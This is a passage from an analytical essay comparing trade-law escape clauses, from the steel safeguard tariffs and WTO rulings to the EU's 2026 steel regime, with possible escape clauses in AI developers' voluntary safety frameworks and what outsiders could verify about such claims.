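Beshkar and Bond take the cap and the checked escape as given and look for the best version. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, ask whether a different kind of rule would be better. In their model, a principal sets the rules for an agent who knows more but is always biased toward higher actions. If the cost of checking is low enough, the best rule is what they call a threshold with an escape clause. The agent either picks any action below the threshold, or requests a check and receives the efficient action above it.

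If checking takes more resources, the principal may do better by checking only intermediate actions and allowing both small and very large ones unchecked. As with the exact 20% tariff, this can work because a party with a moderate need doesn't want to take such a large action, so only a desperate one will. In AI, the most drastic releases would then go unexamined, which hardly anyone would accept when one false claim could be catastrophic.

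Another reason to prefer the threshold is that Halac and Yared find it optimal at any cost of checking if the principal can't commit in advance to inefficient outcomes after it has decided whether to check and seen the result. Most regulators are probably in this position, because they will find it hard to insist on an obviously wasteful outcome once they have seen the evidence.

Voluntary safety frameworks have no principal, because the developer judges its own claims that an escape is justified. To use any escape clause that depends on checking those claims, the developer would have to let someone it can't overrule judge them.

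### Proof or price

Trade offers some evidence on what restrains abuse of escape clauses. In work going back to 2009, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc has argued that having to justify an escape has restrained governments more than any duty to compensate their partners. On his view, a government that wants to escape makes an appeal to exception, in which it has to show that its circumstances justify special treatment.

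In *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility*, Pelc (2016) objects that the main existing explanation of how such clauses are designed conflicts with countries' domestic reasons for signing trade agreements. This objection is serious for any clause that relies on price alone. If a government signs partly so that it can refuse its own industries later, a clause it can use for a fee helps little, because the industries will tell it to pay. A clause that requires proof lets the government reply that the injury isn't bad enough. This may be part of what Pelc means when he writes, in *The Great Recession and Beyond* (2016), that countries seek such provisions because of their constraints. A chief executive could give impatient investors the same reply.

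The WTO's founding in 1995 provides a rough test. Under the old GATT rules, a country that used the clause had to agree on compensation or face retaliation. The new rules waived this for up to three years under certain conditions, but a country still had to show injury. If having to compensate or face retaliation had been the main restraint, governments should have rushed to use the clause. Bown (2002) reports that they took only 20 measures under it in the first five years.

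This only partly supports Pelc. The new rules also introduced the waiting period, which may have discouraged some governments. And Bown reports that in 1995–97 alone, governments imposed 333 definitive antidumping measures, which are duties on imports priced unfairly low and also require an investigation and proof of injury. A requirement to prove injury clearly doesn't restrain governments much by itself, and its effect must depend largely on how demanding the standard is and who applies it.

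Beshkar and Bond's data suggest that investigations under the escape clause do filter claims. Of 226 cases that governments opened between 1996 and 2009, only 96 ended in a decision to protect at least some of the products. Governments may have opened some of the others to placate an industry, so the data don't cleanly measure how many false claims the procedure stopped. Beshkar and Bond also cite a product-level finding by Pelc (2009) that there is less free room below the cap in sectors that have used trade remedies (measures such as antidumping duties and the escape clause). This could be because a provable escape makes governments willing to accept tighter limits, or because tight limits drive industries to seek remedies.

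*Does Institutional Design Matter?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2016) compares the effects of regional and bilateral agreements on trade itself. It uses a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from features such as their size and distance apart. It finds that unconstrained escape provisions make these agreements less effective at increasing trade, and that adding some restrictions more than makes up for the loss. This is good evidence against unrestricted escape, and it fits Pelc's remark in *The Bad News* (2016) that fears of flexibility doing more harm than good are "not unfounded". It doesn't settle whether the restrictions should require a party to justify its escape or to pay for it.

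Bagwell and Staiger also leave the question open. Their model makes them wary of the decision to waive compensation, but they acknowledge that the WTO may have meant its stronger courts to establish the facts directly. On balance, the record shows that a clause that requires no compensation can still go largely unused if its users have to prove their need. It doesn't show that requiring proof would be enough where nobody can check the claim, and some of the claims an AI developer would make can't be checked.

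### What outsiders can check about an AI developer

Test results are among the easier things to check, because an outside evaluator with access to the model can rerun the tests. But rerunning them isn't always enough, because a developer that wants to use an escape clause often has to argue that its model adds little danger, and so benefits from weak tests. The evaluator also needs the time and tools to look for dangerous abilities independently. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic promised employee-like access in September 2026 could probably do this, but someone who only reads the company's report could not.

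Incident logs can show whether a model has already misbehaved or helped an attacker. An outsider can usually confirm that an entry is genuine by comparing it with other records. A missing entry is much harder to find, so a log is better evidence if the system records each entry automatically and immediately sends a copy outside the company.

An outside team can test security by trying to steal a dummy file from the servers that hold the model. If the team fails, that shows only what it could do in the time it had, and a foreign intelligence service might do better. Another drawback is that the findings would have to be kept secret, because they would be useful to thieves. The test may also take too long. If a rival's release has caused the emergency, a two-month audit may finish after the developer has lost the customers it was trying to keep.

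Outsiders can only partly verify claims of commercial pressure. An accountant can confirm that a company has cash for five more months, but the company chose the spending that left it short, and nobody can observe whether its investors would have left if it had waited. Intent is even harder to verify. One developer may release early because it sincerely believes that waiting no longer protects anyone, while another may have wanted to release anyway and used a rival as an excuse. Both would produce the same memos, so a clause that depends on motive will mostly reward companies that write good justifications. For claims like these, a fee or a waiting period for using the clause is more useful than an investigation, because it works without anyone having to establish the truth.

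A developer may also justify an escape with a forecast, such as a claim that a rival will have an equally dangerous model within three months. Nobody can verify this claim yet. If the developer regularly deposits dated forecasts with someone outside the company, an outsider can at most confirm that the developer believed the forecast before needing it to justify an escape. After a year or two, the outsider could also check whether the developer's forecasts tend to overestimate how close rivals are.

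## How a trade safeguard works from trigger to expiry

Trade law has unusually detailed rules for proving that an escape is justified. Trade lawyers call a temporary import restriction under these rules a safeguard measure. Before imposing one, a government must establish certain facts in public, and other governments can then challenge its findings before WTO judges. The escape clause began in a 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico. Three years later, as Beshkar and Bond recount, Congress pressed President Truman to include one in every future agreement, and very similar language became Article XIX of the GATT. The Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect with the WTO in 1995, added a fuller procedure.

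The tariffs that the United States imposed on steel in 2002 went through most of this procedure. In June 2001 the Bush administration asked the US International Trade Commission (ITC) to investigate whether imports were injuring American steelmakers. *United States*, Grossman and Sykes's commentary on the case, recounts that the ITC divided the products among 27 industries. It found injury from imports in eight industries and none in fifteen, and its commissioners split evenly on four. American law bars the president from acting where the ITC finds no injury, but lets him decide when the commissioners tie. On March 5, 2002, President Bush announced tariffs of 8% to 30%, in ten measures.

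### What the government must prove

Article XIX requires that the increase in imports result from "unforeseen developments" and from the government's own trade obligations, such as a tariff cut. Without this condition, a government could promise a cut that it already expected to reverse, and collect its partners' concessions in return. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products* describes an early case in which Czechoslovakia complained that the United States had withdrawn a tariff cut on women's fur felt hats. In 1951 a working party of GATT members decided that a development was unforeseen if it came after the negotiations and nobody could reasonably expect the negotiators to have foreseen it. A change in hat styles didn't count by itself, but the American negotiators could not have known how far the new fashion would favor imports, so the United States met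 the condition.

In later decades governments largely ignored this requirement. Grossman and Sykes explain that the drafters expected the GATT to last only a few years, and that it is hard to say what negotiators should have foreseen thirty or forty years ahead. Neither the American statute of 1974 nor the Agreement on Safeguards mentions the requirement. In 1999 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in WTO disputes, revived it, reasoning that judges may not treat a treaty clause as if it had no effect. It later added that a government must show, before it acts, that it has met the requirement. The ITC had paid little attention to this in its main steel investigation, so the administration asked for an extra report, which arrived a month before the tariffs. The administration used it to cite the Asian financial crisis, the fall in steel demand after the Soviet Union broke up, strong American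 demand and the rising dollar.

The government must also show that imports have risen, in absolute terms or relative to domestic production. This prevents it from using the clause for an industry that is shrinking for reasons unrelated to trade. The ITC usually looks at a five-year trend, but the Appellate Body has held, without giving figures, that the increase must be "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough" to cause serious injury.

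The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* defines serious injury as a "significant overall impairment" in the industry's position. A threat of serious injury is enough only if the injury is clearly imminent and the threat is shown by facts rather than conjecture. The high bar keeps governments from treating ordinary competition as an emergency. Investigators must examine a list of indicators, including sales, productivity, profits and employment, and the Appellate Body has ruled against governments whose reports failed to discuss one of them.

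The imports must be a cause of the injury, and the government may not blame them for harm from other causes. Otherwise an industry could win protection from the results of its own mistakes. In a dispute over wheat gluten, for example, imports into the United States had risen by 38% in five years, but American producers had expanded their capacity by 68%. Their profits had fallen and many of their plants were partly idle. The Appellate Body held that the ITC had not properly separated the damage caused by imports from that caused by the expansion.

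### Investigation and notice

A government can establish these facts only through a public investigation. Importers, exporters and others can present evidence, respond to one another and argue over whether the measure would serve the public interest, and the investigators must publish their reasoning. This makes it harder for a minister to grant protection as a favor to a well-connected industry. Companies may keep trade secrets out of the published report, but investigators can ask them for a public summary. If a company claims secrecy without good reason and refuses to release even a summary, the investigators may disregard its evidence. A similar rule would suit AI developers, who have real secrets to protect but may also be tempted to claim secrecy to hide weak test results.

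The ITC's steel investigation took about six months. When such a delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, a government may act on a preliminary finding for up to 200 days. This temporary measure should be a tariff, refunded if the full investigation finds no injury, and its duration counts toward the safeguard's maximum length. These limits discourage governments from declaring an emergency just to skip the investigation, although a false alarm still gives the industry some months of protection.

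The government must also notify a WTO committee when it opens an investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act. Before the measure starts, it must offer to consult the main exporting countries. These duties prevent the government from suspending its trade commitments without telling its partners and giving them a chance to respond first.

### Limits on the measure

A safeguard measure may go only as far as necessary to prevent or remedy the injury and help the industry adjust. A quota normally may not push imports below their average over the last three representative years. The rules set no comparable limit for tariffs. The largest group of ITC commissioners recommended a 20% tariff on flat-rolled steel, and Bush imposed 30%. The White House's *Components of the President's Decision* (2002) defended the higher rate on the grounds that it would better help producers adjust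 and would not unduly burden steel users.

The measure must also cover imports from every country, except developing countries that supply very little. Otherwise, a government could spare its allies or single out one efficient competitor. Bush nevertheless exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan, which had free trade agreements with the United States. WTO law is unsettled on whether such exemptions are allowed. But a government that exempts a country must at least leave that country's imports out of its proof of injury, a rule trade lawyers call parallelism.

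To keep temporary protection from becoming permanent, the rules limit a measure to four years at first, or up to eight if the government shows that it is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting. If a measure is planned to last more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals, which gives the industry a reason to adapt instead of waiting for an extension. If the measure lasts more than three years, the government must also review it by the halfway point. Bush set the steel measures for three years and a day, about a year less than the ITC had recommended. The extra day made a review compulsory, and the ITC delivered its report for that review in September 2003.

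A government that uses the clause is supposed to offer its partners something in return, such as lower tariffs on other goods, so that it doesn't pass its industry's troubles on to them. If they can't agree within 30 days, the partners may withdraw concessions of equivalent value. The three-year reprieve from retaliation applies only if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure conforms to the Agreement. A government that fails these conditions isn't entitled to the reprieve, but it may still avoid retaliation for a long time, because judges can take well over a year to decide whether a measure conforms. The planned length of the steel tariffs matched the three-year reprieve almost to the day.

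After a safeguard ends, a government must wait before protecting the same product again, which keeps it from stringing temporary measures together forever. The wait lasts as long as the measure did, and at least two years. Bagwell and Staiger borrowed this waiting period for their model. The rule is milder for measures of 180 days or less. A government may introduce another one a year after it introduced the last, provided it hasn't used more than two on that product in the previous five years.

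### The steel tariffs before the judges

The European Union complained on March 7, 2002, two days after Bush's announcement, and seven other WTO members followed. In July 2003 a panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, ruled against all ten measures. The table gives the panel's findings on two of the conditions for six of the products. It draws on Grossman and Sykes and on *United States* (2003), the WTO Appellate Body's later ruling on appeal.

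| Product | Tariff the ITC plurality recommended | Tariff imposed | Panel accepted the finding of increased imports | Panel accepted the analysis of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-rolled steel | 20% | 30% | No | No |
| Hot-rolled bar | 20% | 30% | No | No |
| Reinforcing bar | 10% | 15% | Yes | No |
| Fittings and flanges | 13% | 13% | Yes | No |
| Stainless steel bar | 15% | 15% | Yes | No |
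| Stainless steel rod | Above 15% | 15% | No | Yes |

Imports of hot-rolled bar grew by 52.5% between 1996 and 2000. But in the part of 2001 covered by the ITC's data, they were 28.9% lower than in the same part of 2000, so the panel didn't accept that a surge was still under way. Imports of reinforcing bar had also fallen recently, but only after tripling, and the panel let the ITC's finding on them stand.

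The measures also failed the requirement of unforeseen developments. The panel was willing to treat the Asian crisis and the effects of the Soviet breakup as unforeseen, but the ITC's extra report had described their effect on the steel market only in general terms. It didn't show, product by product, how far these events had raised imports or how much harm the added imports had done. The ITC also hadn't explained to the panel's satisfaction why its conclusions stayed the same after it excluded imports from the exempted countries.

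The Appellate Body upheld most of this on November 10, 2003. It did not examine the panel's findings on causation because the other failures were enough to make every measure illegal.

The ruling also ended the ban on retaliation, because the ban protects only measures that conform to the rules. The European Union had prepared tariffs on more than $2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on December 4, six days before WTO members formally adopted the ruling.

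By then the tariffs had been in force for more than twenty of their planned thirty-six months. The United States owed its partners nothing for that period, because WTO rulings generally require a member to change its policy but not to compensate for past harm. The threat of retaliation worked, but it spared exporters only about the last fifteen months of tariffs.

### Are the tests impossible to pass?

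By the time Sykes (2003) published *The safeguards mess*, governments had lost every decided WTO dispute over a safeguard measure. One reason is that judges had come to expect more of the government using the clause. In the 1951 hat case, the working party found the evidence of serious injury inconclusive, but held that the United States was "entitled to the benefit of any reasonable doubt". Czechoslovakia lost because it couldn't show that there had been no serious injury. WTO judges instead ask whether the government's own report gives a "reasoned and adequate" explanation, so a government with a poor report can lose even if its industry is in trouble. Grossman and Sykes accept that governments should have to explain themselves, but they object that no explanation can be adequate when the question governments must answer makes no sense.

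The question is whether increased imports caused an injury. Suppose American buyers want 100 tons of steel at the world price. American mills can profitably make 80 tons, and imports supply the other 20. Then the mills' energy costs rise, and they can profitably make only 60 tons, so imports double to 40. Nothing abroad has changed, but imports appear to have caused the damage. The government must then separate the harm due to imports from the harm due to rising costs. But the 20 tons that the mills stopped making are the same 20 tons that buyers now import instead. Sykes therefore calls the required demonstration logically impossible.

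The original clause largely avoided this problem, because it required that a tariff cut had raised imports above the level they would otherwise have reached. The steel panel partly restored this kind of test when it asked how far the Asian crisis and the Soviet breakup had raised imports. But Grossman and Sykes point out that a rigorous answer might require a model of the world market for each of the 27 industries, and that the data to build one are often missing. Some economists they cite would ask only whether the harm came from a change in foreign supply. In the example above it didn't, so under that test the clause wouldn't apply.

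A later article, *Unforeseen Developments Before and After US Safeguard Measure on PV Products* (2023), defends part of the case law. It acknowledges that governments have failed the unforeseen-developments test in almost every dispute, but argues that the test isn't excessively hard and that the drafting history doesn't rule out reviving it. The steel case gives this some support, because the ITC still treated the condition as an afterthought more than two years after the Appellate Body revived it. In 2021 a panel rejected China's complaint against American safeguard tariffs on solar products, so a government can win. The test is probably also easier to pass than the record of defeats suggests, since exporters choose which measures to challenge and have every reason to pick weak ones.

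None of this answers the objection about causation, but Grossman and Sykes themselves expect governments to pass the causation test sometimes, for instance when imports and injury happen to move together. They object that the cases that pass will match the deserving cases only by chance. The test is therefore better described as arbitrary than impossible. It is also hard for a government's lawyers to predict, because WTO judges themselves interpret it differently. *Judicial Conflicts between Panels and the Appellate Body* finds "huge discrepancies" between the two levels of judges, even on core concepts such as causation and increased imports.

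Jones (2004), in *The safeguards mess revisited*, asks whether governments should use this kind of protection at all. Anyone who thinks they shouldn't may welcome a clause that hardly any government can use. But Sykes warns that the pressure for protection would remain and might lead to something worse, such as open-ended deals in which exporting countries agree to limit their own sales.

### Whom the tests keep out

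If governments expect to lose whenever a partner complains, the honest ones may stop using the clause. Hoekman and Mavroidis (2023) conclude in *Reassessing the safeguards mess* that the case law made safeguard measures harder to use and led to more discriminatory restrictions instead.

Goldstein and Sykes (2025) go further in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, arguing that rigid rules, including the safeguard rulings, eroded American support for the WTO until the United States in effect left it. But the safeguard rulings can explain only a small part of that. They also blame rulings on antidumping duties and Chinese state-owned firms, and the difficulty of changing any rule when every member has to agree. They concede that temporary measures are of little use against China's long-term industrial policies, so even an easy escape clause would not have met the main American complaint.

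The steel case suggests that the tests deter some governments more than others. The United States had already lost disputes over its safeguard measures on wheat gluten and lamb, and WTO members adopted a third ruling against it, on steel line pipe, three days after Bush announced the new tariffs. It went ahead even though it was likely to lose again, because defeat was more than a year away and would bring little penalty. A government that cares about keeping its word has more reason to avoid a clause that will probably put it in breach. Tests that almost nobody passes may therefore keep out mainly the careful governments, while others use the clause to gain a period of protection without penalty. One case can't show how common this is, but the incentive exists wherever judgment comes late and carries no penalty for the time already gained.

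An AI safety commitment could go wrong in the same way. It might let a developer release a model early if a rival's release had "caused" it serious commercial harm. But the developer may have lost customers because its own model was late or poor, and an auditor would struggle to separate the two causes. A cautious developer would avoid using such a clause, while a reckless one would release its model and argue about the cause afterwards. An auditor could much more easily check whether a rival had released a model that scored above a stated level on a named test.

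## What happened when states used or avoided the trade clause

Governments seldom used the trade escape clause even before WTO judges made it so hard to defend. Rosendorff and Milner report that they invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, against more than two thousand antidumping actions since 1970 alone. Use was also falling, from 3.9 times a year up to 1984 to 3.2 times a year in the following decade. (Those rates imply a total nearer 170, so the figure of 150 is approximate.)

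The United States had pressed for the clause, but its own industries came to use it rarely. The country opened 92 escape-clause cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries won import relief. In the early 1980s, American firms filed about 90 complaints a year over dumping and foreign subsidies. By the early 1990s, they were filing fewer than one escape-clause case a year.

The raw counts overstate the difference, because an antidumping duty applies to a product from one country, while a safeguard measure covers nearly all exporters. A government that wants to restrict steel from ten countries needs ten antidumping duties or one safeguard. But even if every ten antidumping actions are counted as one, governments took about eight a year from 1970 to 1994, more than twice the rate at which they used the escape clause.

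### Cheaper ways to keep imports out

A government that used Article XIX had to prove serious injury, restrict imports from friendly countries as well as rivals, and either compensate exporters or accept retaliation. It could get much the same protection through other means with lighter requirements.

One easier method was the voluntary export restraint, in which an exporting country agrees, usually under pressure, to limit its own sales. Suppose foreign carmakers sell 100,000 cars a year in a country at $10,000 each, of which $2,000 is profit. They agree to sell only 80,000, and the shortage pushes the price up to $11,000. They lose $40 million in profit on the cars they no longer sell, but earn an extra $80 million on the rest. If the importing country's government had raised the price by the same amount with a tariff, it would have collected the $80 million itself.

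Exporters therefore tended to accept these restraints, especially when the alternative was an antidumping duty. The restraint automatically compensated them through the higher prices that car buyers paid. The importing government gave up some revenue, but it could single out one country and didn't have to prove anything. A restraint works less well if carmakers from other countries fill the gap, because then the price hardly rises.

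Antidumping duties were easy to use for a different reason. The importing government accuses foreign firms of selling at unfairly low prices, so it owes no compensation. It can also act against a single country, and it needs to show less injury than under Article XIX. The economists Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa argue that firms choose antidumping complaints because they are more likely to win them than escape-clause petitions. Rosendorff and Milner attribute the difference to governments rejecting escape-clause petitions because granting one means compensating foreigners or facing retaliation.

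Many governments could also raise tariffs without any special procedure, because their tariffs were below their ceilings. Between 1995 and 2010, governments in Beshkar and Bond's data opened safeguard cases on only 0.39% of product lines and adopted measures on 0.16%. The room below the ceilings probably explains much of this low use in smaller markets. It explains less in the largest markets, where tariffs are usually close to their ceilings and antidumping duties were the more practical substitute.

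Vague thresholds can similarly let an AI developer depart from its commitments without invoking an escape clause, so the number of times it has invoked one is a poor measure of how often it has departed from them.

### The attempt to make governments use the clause

Trade officials knew that governments were avoiding the official clause. In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, they tried to make the clause more attractive relative to the alternatives. They banned voluntary export restraints and waived compensation for the first three years of a safeguard, under the conditions described above. They also tried to tighten the rules on antidumping.

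The reform had a modest effect at best. Bown counts 20 safeguard measures in the WTO's first five years, or four a year, barely more than before. Use then picked up somewhat. Between 1996 and 2009, 96 investigations led to protection, about seven a year, which is roughly double the rate in the last decade of the GATT. But the WTO also had more members, and they could no longer legally ask for export restraints, so these figures don't show that waiving compensation caused the increase.

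Antidumping kept spreading. Governments imposed 333 definitive measures in 1995–97, an average of 111 a year. *Tariff Liberalization and Increased Administrative Protection* finds that the number of countries bringing antidumping cases had roughly tripled since the late 1980s, with all of the growth coming from new enforcement agencies in developing economies. The reform had removed one of the main objections to the official clause, but antidumping still required no compensation at any stage and had a lower standard of proof. The strict rulings on safeguards then made the official clause riskier to use. For drafting, the important factor is how burdensome the clause is compared with the alternatives. The negotiators reduced that burden, but the official clause still wasn't the least burdensome option.

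### Security and emergency tariffs

The United States has since relied on even less demanding provisions. GATT Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. Article XXI is an exception rather than an escape clause, so it has no time limit and requires no compensation. The corresponding American law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, lets the president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security.

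In March 2018, President Trump used Section 232 to impose tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum. The United States argued that it alone could judge its security needs. WTO panels rejected this argument in December 2022, finding no emergency of the kind Article XXI requires. But the United States had blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so an American appeal kept the rulings from taking effect. In 2025, Trump raised both tariffs to 50%. Bush's steel tariffs, imposed under the official escape clause, had lasted only twenty-one months.

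A safety framework could have a similar gap if its escape clause for commercial emergencies were strict but its national security exception were loosely worded. A developer with government customers could then describe many releases as security matters.

Also in 2025, Trump used an emergency-powers law to impose double-digit tariffs on almost every country. The Supreme Court struck these down in February 2026, and he replaced them the same month with a worldwide tariff of 10%, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). He based the new tariff on Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used for tariffs before. Section 122 is meant for balance-of-payments trouble, which is roughly when a country pays out far more abroad than it takes in. It allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, and Congress must approve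 any extension.

The US Court of International Trade ruled against this tariff as well. Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that two businesses then urged the appeals court to uphold the ruling, arguing that Trump had misapplied the balance-of-payments law. On June 11, the appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariff during the litigation because it thought the government was likely to win. The tariff was due to expire on July 24, so unless the court reached a final decision within about six weeks, the government would get the full 150 days of protection whether or not the tariff was legal.

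American courts, unlike WTO judges, can provide some remedy for tariffs already collected. The trade court ordered refunds for all importers who had paid illegal tariffs, though the government has contested the order, as Law360 reported in *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. Refunds reduce what a government can gain by acting first and defending itself later. But they go to importers, so a foreign exporter that lost sales gets nothing.

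After the courts closed the first route, the government substituted a lower tariff with a fixed end date, and Congress had a say in extending it. Closing one escape route can push a determined government toward a narrower one, though it won't stop the government from acting.

### What happened when the EU's steel safeguard expired

The European Union introduced its steel safeguard in 2018, partly because it feared that the United States' own escape, the Section 232 tariffs, would divert steel to Europe. The EU let the safeguard expire when it reached its eight-year limit on June 30, 2026. The next day, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1384 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced it with a much stricter regime.

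| | Safeguard, until June 30, 2026 | Replacement, from July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-free imports per year | About 36 million tonnes | About 18 million tonnes |
| Duty on imports above the quota | 25% | 50% |
| Quotas grow each year | Yes | No |
| Basis in trade law | Agreement on Safeguards | Renegotiation under GATT Article XXVIII |

The tariff rates come from EUbusiness, and the quota figures come from *Twin Barriers Force a Trade Reset* (2026), an analysis by the Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). SMM notes that the industry now calls the arrangement permanent. The European Commission's customs notice is still headed *New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries*, although the new regime is no longer based on the safeguard rules.

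In this case the time limit ended the suspension on schedule, but the EU then amended its original commitment instead of returning to it. Article XXVIII lets a member permanently change a tariff ceiling after negotiating with its main suppliers over compensation. If the talks fail, the member may still make the change, and the suppliers may withdraw equivalent concessions.

This approach is defensible. The EU blames long-running worldwide overcapacity in steelmaking, and a temporary measure is a poor fit for a lasting problem. An open amendment with compensation is arguably more honest than repeated claims of supposed emergencies. But the new regime took effect while negotiations were still going on, according to the Commission's announcement in CDE Almería's *Entran en vigor nuevas normas para proteger a la industria siderúrgica*. Exporters therefore faced the restrictions before they knew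 what they would receive in return. Five Japanese steel industry groups called the measure "inappropriate and regrettable", according to Argus Media's *Japan steel groups slam new EU safeguard measure* (2026).

The EU still uses the official clause. In September 2026, it imposed a provisional safeguard on a specialized steel product, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission imposes provisional safeguard measures on imports of grain-oriented electrical steel* (2026). It seems to use the clause when the procedure suits it and turn to other measures when the clause is too restrictive.

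The steel case suggests that if an AI commitment sets an end date for suspensions, it also needs a rule on amendments. Otherwise, a developer could release a model under a ninety-day suspension and rewrite the commitment on day ninety. The rule could, for instance, bar the developer from loosening a commitment while it is suspended and for some months afterwards.

### Do escape clauses lead countries to promise more?

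Escape clauses may still lead countries to promise more, as Sykes argued, even when governments avoid the official one. This is hard to test because governments choose their escape clauses and commitments together. A country that already favors trade might cut its tariffs and adopt an antidumping law at the same time, without either causing the other. Or it might cut tariffs first and adopt the law when its industries complain.

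Kucik and Reinhardt address this problem in their study of the GATT and the WTO. They compare countries that have a domestic antidumping law with countries that don't, since a government can hardly use the antidumping rules without a law and an agency to apply them. They find that joining the WTO also makes a country more likely to adopt such a law, so they model the two decisions together. They also correct for the fact that the countries that join are not a random selection. After these corrections, countries with an antidumping law are significantly more likely to join, to accept tighter tariff ceilings, and to charge lower tariffs in practice.

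This is the best evidence that a way out encourages commitment, but corrections of this kind are fragile because they usually depend on finding a factor that leads a country to adopt an antidumping law without otherwise affecting its trade policy. Such factors are rare. The average effect can also hide large differences between countries. Among countries that use antidumping, *Tariff Liberalization and Increased Administrative Protection* cites planned Uruguay Round cuts in industrial tariffs ranging from nothing for Chile to 16.5 percentage points for India.

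Which feature of an antidumping law matters is also unclear. Kucik and Reinhardt treat the law as a source of flexibility. Beshkar and Bond suggest that it lowers the cost of verification, because the country already has investigators and procedures in place. If they are right, an AI developer would be more willing to accept a strict threshold if it already had outside evaluators who could quickly check a request to use the escape clause, even if the clause itself weren't lax.

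Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015), in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, look instead at 587 regional and bilateral agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. These vary more than the WTO, where most of the rules are fixed when a country joins. They measure an agreement's depth by how many of 48 liberalizing provisions it contains, on matters such as services, investment and product standards. They measure its flexibility by how many of four escape provisions it contains: a general safeguard, antidumping duties, duties against subsidies, and a right to suspend tariff cuts during balance-of-payments trouble.

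Deeper agreements are more flexible. The deepest agreements are 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to contain all four escape provisions, and their period for phasing in tariff cuts is about eight years longer. The result for escape provisions holds when agreements between rich and poor countries are analyzed separately, when the 147 agreements that scored zero on depth are dropped, and when the analysis allows for a general trend over time.

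The relationship is weaker among democracies, which tend to include escape provisions even in shallow agreements. The shallower agreements contained an average of 2.9 of the four provisions when all members were democracies, and about 2 otherwise. In deep agreements, both groups averaged about 3.6. Baccini and colleagues argue that democratic leaders want access to less visible kinds of protection because voters notice a high tariff and may punish the government for it, but few follow antidumping cases. Company executives may have similar reasons to prefer a technical reinterpretation of a safety commitment to an announced suspension.

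This study provides weaker evidence of cause and effect than Kucik and Reinhardt's. Baccini and colleagues don't test whether depth leads to flexibility or the reverse, though they suspect it is mostly the former. Negotiators usually decide how ambitious an agreement will be before they discuss escape provisions, and a more ambitious agreement threatens more industries, which then lobby for protection. If so, the escape provisions are partly a concession to those industries, made after the depth was chosen. The agreement might still have been impossible without them, but the data cover only agreements that countries signed, so they can't show this or whether flexibility persuades countries to join. Part of the pattern may also arise simply because long, carefully drafted treaties contain more provisions of every kind.

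### Do escape clauses help countries keep their promises?

The evidence on compliance is weaker. Kucik and Reinhardt's finding on lower tariffs comes closest, but it is better evidence of openness, because a country that has promised to keep a tariff below 30% complies whether it charges 10% or 25%. Ordinary tariff rates also normally leave out antidumping duties, so a government could lower its tariffs and then restore some of the protection with those duties.

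*Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements* (Johns 2014), a theoretical paper, helps explain why compliance can be a misleading measure. It argues that greater depth makes both full compliance and a stable agreement less likely, and that greater rigidity makes full compliance more likely but the agreement less stable.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a given year, keeping its promise causes a government a loss of between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Using the escape clause halves this loss but adds a penalty. Leaving the agreement avoids this loss entirely but gives up future benefits worth 50. The government picks the option with the smallest total loss. A deeper agreement raises the loss from keeping the promise by a quarter.

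| Agreement | Complies fully | Uses the clause | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, penalty of 10 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Shallow, penalty of 20 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Deep, penalty of 10 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Deep, penalty of 20 | 32% | 16% | 52% |

Doubling the penalty doubles the chance of full compliance in both agreements, but it also makes governments more likely to leave. Someone who looked only at the governments that stayed would think the stricter clause had worked very well. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, raising the penalty doesn't reduce stability until the penalty reaches the ceiling. Here, each increase drives out some governments because the clause relieves only part of their burden.

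Johns concludes that, among treaties with similar benefits from trade, deep ones should be flexible and shallow ones rigid. Baccini and colleagues' results support this only in part. Deep agreements do have more escape provisions, but they also place more conditions on using them, even compared with shallower agreements that have the same number of provisions. For example, an agreement might require members to follow WTO rules on safeguards, or allow safeguards only while tariff cuts are being phased in. Johns could still be right, because such conditions may add little to the burden of escaping, and the study can't fully hold the benefits of trade constant. But the results suggest that negotiators of ambitious agreements want escape clauses that are available and hard to abuse, rather than simply easy to use.

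The study of trade flows by Bearce and colleagues supports that preference up to a point. It finds that some restrictions on escape make an agreement better at increasing trade, but too many make it worse. Most existing agreements would probably increase trade more if their escape provisions were stricter.

Even these restrictions exist partly because exporters, who want to keep their access to foreign markets, press their governments to limit the other country's use of escape clauses. South Korea's car industry, for instance, lobbied hard during trade talks with the United States for changes that would make American antidumping duties harder to impose. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework has no negotiating partner pressing for such limits, so its escape clause is likely to be even looser unless employees, customers or regulators press for them instead.

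## Suspension and withdrawal outside trade

Arms control treaties seldom contain escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner observe that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on long-range nuclear weapons and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles have no provision for temporary escape. Some of these treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, and some expire on a fixed date. They attribute the lack of escape clauses to domestic politics. Voters and lobbies are less organized on arms control than on trade, and the military, which has the most at stake, often helps to negotiate the treaty. Leaders therefore face fewer sudden demands to break the treaty.

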